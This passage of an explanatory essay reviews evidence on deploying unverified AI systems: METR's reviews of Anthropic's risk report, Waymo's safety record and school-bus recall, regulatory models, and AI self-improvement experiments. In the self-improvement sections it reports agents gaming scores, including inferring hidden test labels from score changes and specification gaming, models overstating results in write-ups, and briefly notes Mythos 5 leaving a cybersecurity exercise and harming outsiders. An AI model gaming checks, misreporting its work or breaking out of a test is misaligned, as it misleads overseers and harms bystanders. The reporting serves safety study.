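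In November, METR reviewed the same section of the August report, this time with access to a private version and a large amount of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

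*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A reader of the public version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was further below 2, and more certain of being below it, than it was.

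A warning threshold is meant to make a company take more care before a danger arrives, so crossing one doesn't mean that a catastrophe is near. The threshold is useful only if the company notices in time, and some observers think that Anthropic has been slow. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A few days later, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the corresponding category, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

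Outside evaluators work on terms that the companies help to set. For a routine pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. After a similar test of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) cautioned that it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold or to assess the model's alignment, so a company couldn't fairly cite the test as evidence of either.

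Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review that appeared in May. It had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review based only on the August report. Anthropic used neither veto and redacted nothing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes a pilot of a closer arrangement, in which METR and three other organisations work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

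Giving evaluators more access hasn't meant that the public sees more of the evidence. Alongside its November review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anyone disputing its reading of the redacted evidence would need the same access.

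## AI systems in use without proof of correctness

Once a system is in use, outsiders can count what goes wrong, sometimes without a company's private evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has perhaps the best public record of this kind. It makes a safety case for each new version of its system before release, but its cars use neural networks, and nobody has proved that they drive correctly. The record is therefore a good test of claim (a), that an unverified system cannot work reliably enough to use.

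### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The table gives the counts calculated from its figures. The 95% ranges do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

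| Crashes involving | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The range for serious injuries is wide because it is based on three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement. If the cars' true average were nine serious crashes over this distance, they would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time. Nine would still be 84% below the human figure.

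Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where Waymo's own cars have driven relatively little. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city. The weighting matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

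The rates count vehicles involved in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. When a Waymo car collides with another vehicle, that vehicle usually isn't a Waymo, so the fair comparison is with the rate per driver.

People fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. A federal study estimated that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark from about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities, but even without the correction, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the benchmark. Waymo makes no such correction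 for crashes involving airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

### Checking the company's arithmetic

Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result. Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluations, since much of the data comes from the company or from studies with its partners. Waymo publishes its data and a list of the crash reports it used, so others can repeat the calculation, but the mileage is harder to check because no national rule requires companies to report it.

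The count of serious injuries may also be too low, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the count would double to six, which is still 90% below 58.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless car crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 3% higher in Austin, though Austin had just two crashes. The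 judgements were subjective, and Waymo again supplied the mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides another check, without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their crashes. In Waymo's figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections account for 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 8% of those its cars had. The study can't estimate how often driverless cars crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's.

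Part of the reduction in injuries, though probably only a small part, comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo car, so there were fewer people to hurt. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Claim (a) is therefore false for driving on city streets. An unverified system can work, and by these measures it works much better than the people it replaces. This doesn't mean every such system will. Uber's programme ended after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate its crash rate. They warn that beating the average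 human driver doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

### Deaths, freeways and changing software

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, the difference could be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a match with the human death rate would take 275 million miles, slightly more than Waymo has driven. But that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes freeways and country roads.

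The comparison also provides little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow, which is rare in all five areas. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo's software changed over the period in which these miles were driven. About four-fifths of the miles came after the end of 2024, so the record mostly reflects recent versions. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would leave too little for each. A good average over many versions of any system can't rule out a new, rare fault in the latest one, and in August 2025 Waymo released a version with such a fault.

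### The school bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo explains how these two aims came into conflict.

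The version released on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. The existing features for making way had not caused this before. A programmer who looked at only the predictions or only those features could easily have missed the fault.

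Most of the fleet had the new version by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, after the cases became more frequent. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than people around school buses, but that the Austin school district told the regulator about five more incidents in November, after the update. According to Topka's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), the district had by then documented 19 violations and had asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. A year later, the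 regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

One of them also involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

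Formal verification might have caught the August fault. "Stay stopped while the signals are active" is an exact requirement, and engineers could try to prove that the part of the software that plans the car's movements always meets it. The proof would have to assume that the software has correct information about whether the signals are active. In January it received wrong information, so the proof would not have helped.

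Crash statistics wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because they don't count a car illegally passing a bus unless it hits someone. Waymo and the school district found it by looking for that violation. Waymo later found another fault while its cars were in service. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall in June 2026 after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

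### What aviation, medical and European rules require

Waymo's cars would not meet the target for airliners, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the cars took about 11 million hours to drive 271.3 million miles, and they had a serious crash about once every 3.6 million hours. That rate is nearly 300 times the aviation limit, but a catastrophic failure in an airliner is usually far worse than a serious car crash. People accept a higher rate from a taxi partly because the alternative is a human driver who crashes more often, while a new airliner has to compete with airliners that hardly ever crash.

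Aviation authorities rely on a strict development process for software instead of a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, the usual standard, developers of the most critical software have to trace the code to written requirements and run tests that exercise every decision in it. This process doesn't suit neural networks. A network's code mostly multiplies and adds, so a few inputs can exercise nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and nobody can trace an individual parameter to a requirement.

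Aviation regulators have started with networks that developers freeze before flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI separates "learned" systems, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's machine learning guidance also concentrates on frozen systems. The agency asks developers to define the operating conditions and show that their data covers those conditions. An aircraft system that retrained itself in service would fall outside this guidance.

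In the US, a medical device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. Changes within the plan don't need a new application. For example, the plan for a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the company retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided the new version finds at least 92% of strokes in a test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The company would have to go back to the FDA if it wanted the program to look for tumours as well.

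A regulator approves this kind of gate in advance, and it is probably the most useful of the three models for repeated updates. The new version must pass tests the company committed to before seeing the results, but no one has to prove it correct. This works for a stroke detector because it performs one task and doctors can establish who really had a stroke. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a chatbot, since nobody could list in advance all the ways its next version might differ.

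The European Union's AI Act covers many more products than the FDA's rules and is vaguer. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Depending on the use, appropriate accuracy could be 90% or 99.9%. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions, let people oversee the system, and monitor it after sale. Like the FDA, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one, because they do not count as a substantial modification.

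The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the models don't have to reach any particular level of accuracy.

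### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can relax human checks as an AI system builds up a record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The system can't start a patient on a new medicine, so a licensed professional has already made the original decision to prescribe it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines.

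According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a doctor must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe on its own, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a process in which 250 patients are reviewed in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Counting by class of drug is a sensible precaution, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the system will renew antidepressants correctly.

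In the first stage, a mistake that the doctor notices never reaches the patient. If the doctor finds no mistakes in 250 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate. A clean record over all 1,250 cases would lower that limit to 0.24%, but a mistake in the second stage can reach a patient before a doctor sees it. At an error rate of 0.24%, 50,000 renewals would include 120 wrong ones.

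Once reviewers check only a sample, a new fault can go unnoticed for a while. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a week, an update introduces a fault that makes one in 200 wrong, and reviewers check 100. Each week's sample has a 41% chance of including a wrong prescription. On average, reviewers would see the first one after two or three weeks, by which time about 12 patients would have received a wrong prescription. This would be tolerable for an acne cream but might not be for a blood thinner, because the wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed.

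These checks also measure only whether a doctor agrees with the system, a proxy for whether the patient gets better. The wrong dose of a blood pressure tablet may take months to cause harm, so if patients sign up quickly, the system could get through its first 1,250 patients before anyone knows how they have done. A patient who forgets to mention a new medicine could also mislead both the system and the doctor reviewing its decision.

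Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle points out that many patients now fail to take their medicines, and he cites a figure of 125,000 American deaths a year as a result. That is a fair baseline for deciding whether renewals should be easier to get, but it is less useful for deciding whether Doctronic's system is careful enough, since a simple online form that a doctor approves might also help patients who run out.

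### When a system can do without proof

Waymo's cars and the Utah pilot suggest that people can reasonably use an unverified system when an error does limited harm, someone notices it quickly, a person or a safe default can take over, and the system has to outperform an existing way of doing the job.

The conditions can partly make up for one another. A car can kill someone, so the harm from an error isn't always limited, but a crash is hard to miss and Waymo has a good human benchmark. The school bus fault lasted longer because it was less visible than a crash and because the remote worker, who was supposed to be the fallback, made the same kind of mistake as the car. Staying stopped by default until the signals were clearly off would probably have been safer in that case, but a stopped car can block an ambulance, the sort of problem Waymo's features for making way were meant to solve.

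A general-purpose agent, a language model that uses a computer to do whatever tasks people give it, often has none of these protections unless somebody adds them. The harm it can do depends on what it has access to. An agent that can only draft a letter can waste a few minutes of someone's time, but one with a company's passwords could delete or leak the company's records. When Mythos 5 left its cybersecurity exercise, the harm spread to people who had no part in the test.

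An AI agent's mistakes can stay hidden. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet may look exactly like a right one, and the agent's own summary of its work may leave the mistake out. Waymo's crashes are easier to detect because they leave a damaged car and the law requires Waymo to report them. Nobody keeps a public count of the tasks that agents attempt, so even a complete list of their failures wouldn't give a failure rate.

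Much of the work that AI agents do has no human baseline. Researchers can compare an agent with a person on a defined task, such as fixing a known bug. But there is no figure for how often human assistants with access to someone's email and bank account cause serious damage, so nobody can tell whether an agent causes it 80% less often.

A human fallback is the easiest of the four to provide, since an agent can usually stop and ask. It is useful only if the person has the time and information to answer properly. Someone who approves 200 requests a day may answer like the worker in Michigan. A reviewer who sees only the finished work can't undo an email the agent sent halfway through.

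People can restore much of this protection by narrowing the system's job. A coding agent that works on a copy of a program, with a person reviewing its changes before they go live, can do little immediate harm, and the owner can go back to the old version. This works less well when the program will train the agent's successor. A subtle flaw may then appear only months later, in the new model's behavior, and by then the developers may have used that model to build another.

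## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

Experiments are the most direct evidence on claim (b), that a system cannot keep improving unless its improvements can be verified. Researchers know how good the system was at the start, control the check that its changes must pass, and can measure the result on tasks the system has never seen. They also don't have to wait months for a flaw to appear.

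### Four kinds of check

In their July 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that can tell a system whether a change is an improvement, from most to least reliable:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a false improvement, provided the specification is right.
2. Execution feedback comes from running a program and recording its test results or benchmark score. A wrong program can still pass the tests, and systems eventually game any fixed benchmark.
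3. Learned judges are models that rate the output. Their own competence limits them, and a system that optimises their ratings can learn to exploit their mistakes.
4. Intrinsic signals come from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among several of its answers. They are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

Less reliable signals apply to more tasks, but Chen, Wang and Qu observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use the more reliable ones. They call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". It comes from comparing different systems on different tasks. Coding and mathematics have reliable checks, but developers also train models heavily on both, so the pattern may overstate how much the checks contribute to self-improvement.

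### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the top two kinds of check. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores candidates. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes some of the better programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Gemini language models propose changes to them. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies deeper ones.
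3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The program goes into the database, and an evolutionary algorithm decides which programs to use in later prompts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system of the same name sped up part of Gemini's training. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which a computer splits into smaller blocks. The split affects the speed but changes the answer only through rounding, so the evaluator mainly had to measure time. AlphaEvolve found a split that made one such operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

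AlphaEvolve, a coding agent powered by Gemini, sped up a matrix multiplication operation used to train Gemini by an average of 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped to improve its own training, but the process was only weakly recursive. The two figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5%. Google would need about 70 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time.

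AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the rule for more than a year before the announcement. In addition, AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The change had to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly before engineers added it to the design. A stricter check makes sense for a chip because nobody can patch it after it is manufactured.

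In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49. Anyone can confirm the new method by multiplying out its formulas, without knowing how reliable AlphaEvolve's Gemini models are. AlphaEvolve was also tested on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and beat it in 20%.

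Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further gains from later use of the system and describes it as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to discard from fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The company chose to publish these successes, and outside mathematics it doesn't say how many attempts failed.

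People still do much of the verification, because they have to write the evaluator, and an evaluator that leaves out a constraint rewards programs that violate it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions.

### An agent that edits its own code

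AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a person gives it, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves its own program. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the system rewrites itself, but it uses a benchmark score instead of a proof.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the most promising agents attempt 200.

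After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The language model never changed, so the gain came entirely from changes to the code around it. For example, the first agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace small pieces of text, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best.

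Zhang and colleagues then tried the evolved agents in conditions that had played no part in their selection.

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with another company's model (o3-mini) | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, a different benchmark, for the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
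| SWE-bench, for the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last gain is small enough to be due to chance, but the others are good evidence that the system didn't just learn the quirks of one benchmark.

Any child agent that ran and could still edit code entered the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score. Requiring a higher score at every step would have ended that line early, although the run might have found another. Because the archive kept every working version, a bad change did no lasting damage.

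Two comparisons suggest that earlier gains made later ones easier. Progress soon slowed when the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, wrote all the modifications. The system also made less progress when it kept only its latest version, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

The score was still only a proxy, and in one case a variant raised its score without making the improvement that the score was supposed to track. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a loop could amplify such problems over successive generations if its benchmark leaves out something people care about. They ran the agents in sandboxes and recorded every change so that people could review it.

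The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive also stayed fixed, so the system couldn't rewrite the whole process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Faster training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest possible version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by about 3× on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

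Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speed-up in this test doesn't imply the same for real training runs. The comparison between models is more useful, because each had the same task, starting code and checks. It shows that newer models are much better at improving a program when they have a reliable check. But no model started from its predecessor's result, so the test doesn't show a 52-fold improvement through a chain of self-modifications.

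Fixed checks also encourage cheating. In a similar contest, models tried to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the fastest and also did the most specification gaming, which means meeting the stated requirements in a way that defeats their purpose.

### Research with a score at the end

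In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did open-ended research that was scored automatically. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, which were often wrong. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

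(method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct answers − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings in a forum. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, several times what two people can work in a week, so the comparison doesn't measure skill alone.

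The agents found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. The test labels were on a separate computer, which returned only an overall score. For each of the five questions they were least sure about, agents changed only that answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. They also retrained models from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Limiting the number of submissions prevented this only when the limit was extreme, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

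Because of these tricks, 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works. Still, the agents' best idea also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, and another worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

In the first test at production scale, the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4. The method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on small models, but here it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. The researchers suspect that they used the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgments.

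### A stronger gate for the same kind of research

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, made cheating harder. It gave agents ten problems, including deception and flattery, and asked them to reduce each one by retraining a small model. The agents submitted their trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test questions. A monitor read their code before it ran, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

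Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements on them. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by exploiting a single benchmark, which mattered because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark didn't generalise.

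For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. Versions of the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A separate check of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%, though it could have missed some.

The headline scores are still a little too high, because each comes from the best of about 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 3 points, the top-scoring method would appear about 8 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark is better evidence, since the agents couldn't use it to select methods.

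In the test closest to building a successor, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to retrain a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result partly resolves the doubt that the Sonnet 4 result raised about large models. But it covers only ten measured problems, and Anthropic cautions that it doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

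### When a model judges its own work

A model's own judgement is a much weaker signal of whether its answers are correct. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The models answered each problem eight times and then chose among these answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer for 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one for only 41.9%.

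Jain calls this gap a "structural ceiling" on how much a model can improve by itself. The figures support the weaker conclusion that the model was poor at selecting among its own answers, but better than random choice. Jain reports that self-selection recovered 36% of the available gain. If that gain is measured from the average accuracy of a single answer, GPT-5.4-mini's average was about 35%, and judging its own answers raised this to 42%.

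A verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when it was more capable than the model it checked, and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when it was less capable. A checker plausibly has to be at least as capable as the model it checks, but these differences amount to three and two problems out of 86. Jain also finds a wider gap for the stronger of two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

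*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) studied what happens when a model keeps revising the same answer. Three small models from 2024 worked on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In half the sequences, the models only criticised their own work. In the other half, they also received one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round.

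DeVilling measured how much the text changed between rounds. Without an outside check, the amount of change fell by 55% from the early rounds to the later ones, and after a single check it rose by 28%. Chen, Wang and Qu treat this as evidence that one outside check restores progress, but a change in wording does not show that the answer improved. A model that has the right answer should stop changing it, and one that receives new information will probably rewrite its text whether or not the answer gets better.

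Accuracy on arithmetic and coding stayed level or fell slightly over the rounds of unaided self-criticism. This agrees with an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues, cited in the survey, that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

Models can improve by training on their own outputs, even without an external check that those outputs are correct. The survey describes a method called Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model answers questions that have no answer key, filters its own solutions and trains on those that pass. This improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding. Another method improved a model's coding by training it on its own sampled programs without filtering them for correctness.

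These results contradict the strictest version of claim (b). However, they may not be evidence of open-ended improvement, because the training could be making the model's existing abilities more reliable rather than creating new ones. Nobody has established where such gains stop. Training that bases a model's reward on its own confidence is also known to reinforce the mistakes the model is most confident about.

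### Research without an answer to copy

Open-ended research is harder still, even with plenty of feedback. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but didn't fully match it.

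In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that other scientists had already studied in work not yet published, and asked those scientists to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both papers. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the results afterwards.

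Two papers are a very small sample, and scientists who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach to it. But the scientists could judge whether a paper answered an important question and whether its evidence supported its conclusions, which no test suite can do. The agents in Anthropic's experiments didn't have to judge whether a question was important, because people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

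### How good the signal has to be

The successful experiments didn't need proof that each change was an improvement. They needed a signal that separated good changes from bad ones well enough, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how well that is. Suppose a fraction p of proposed changes are good, and good and bad changes have effects of equal size. A gate accepts good changes with probability t and bad ones with probability f. The system improves on average if

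p · t > (1 − p) · f.

If one proposed change in ten is good, the gate must accept good changes at more than nine times the rate of bad ones for accepted good changes to outnumber accepted bad ones. A gate that accepts 60% of good changes and 5% of bad ones meets this condition, because out of 1,000 proposals it accepts 60 good changes and 45 bad ones. A gate that requires proof accepts no bad changes, which is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. The condition is easier to meet if the system keeps its old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, because it can abandon a bad change later.

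The same gate may no longer be enough as easy improvements run out. If only one proposal in 100 is good, the gate accepts 6 good changes and about 50 bad ones, and the system gets worse. Claim (b) could therefore be false for the first hundred changes but true for the next thousand, unless the system gets better at proposing changes or its owners improve the gate.

Errors in the proxy can also build up. Suppose each round raises the measured score by two points and lowers some unmeasured quality, such as honesty about failed work, by half a point. The loss is easy to overlook after five rounds, when it is 2.5 points, but it reaches 40 points after 80 rounds. Moser and colleagues proved that something similar can happen even when the gate makes no mistakes about its own bounded score. Chen, Wang and Qu also cite experiments by Gao and colleagues, who optimised models against learned judges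 and found that true quality rose at first and then fell as the optimisation continued.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about such long chains. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, but its language model never changed. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on, but by only 1%. Sonnet 5 retrained a stronger model once, and that model didn't train another. In a September 2026 survey, Wen concludes that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing more of them, but that studies haven't established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

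A better experiment would run for dozens of generations, with each model training the next. The researchers would need to run a large set of tests on every generation, covering honesty and safety as well as ability, and keep those tests out of every gate. They would also have to hide the results from the system, since any score it can access may become another target.

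## AI-assisted research and software work inside companies

AI companies that use their models to help build the next ones have no control group, so an observer has to compare a company's current progress with its earlier progress. METR did this at Anthropic in a November 2026 study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had eleven weeks of access, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

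### Twice as fast on well-specified tasks

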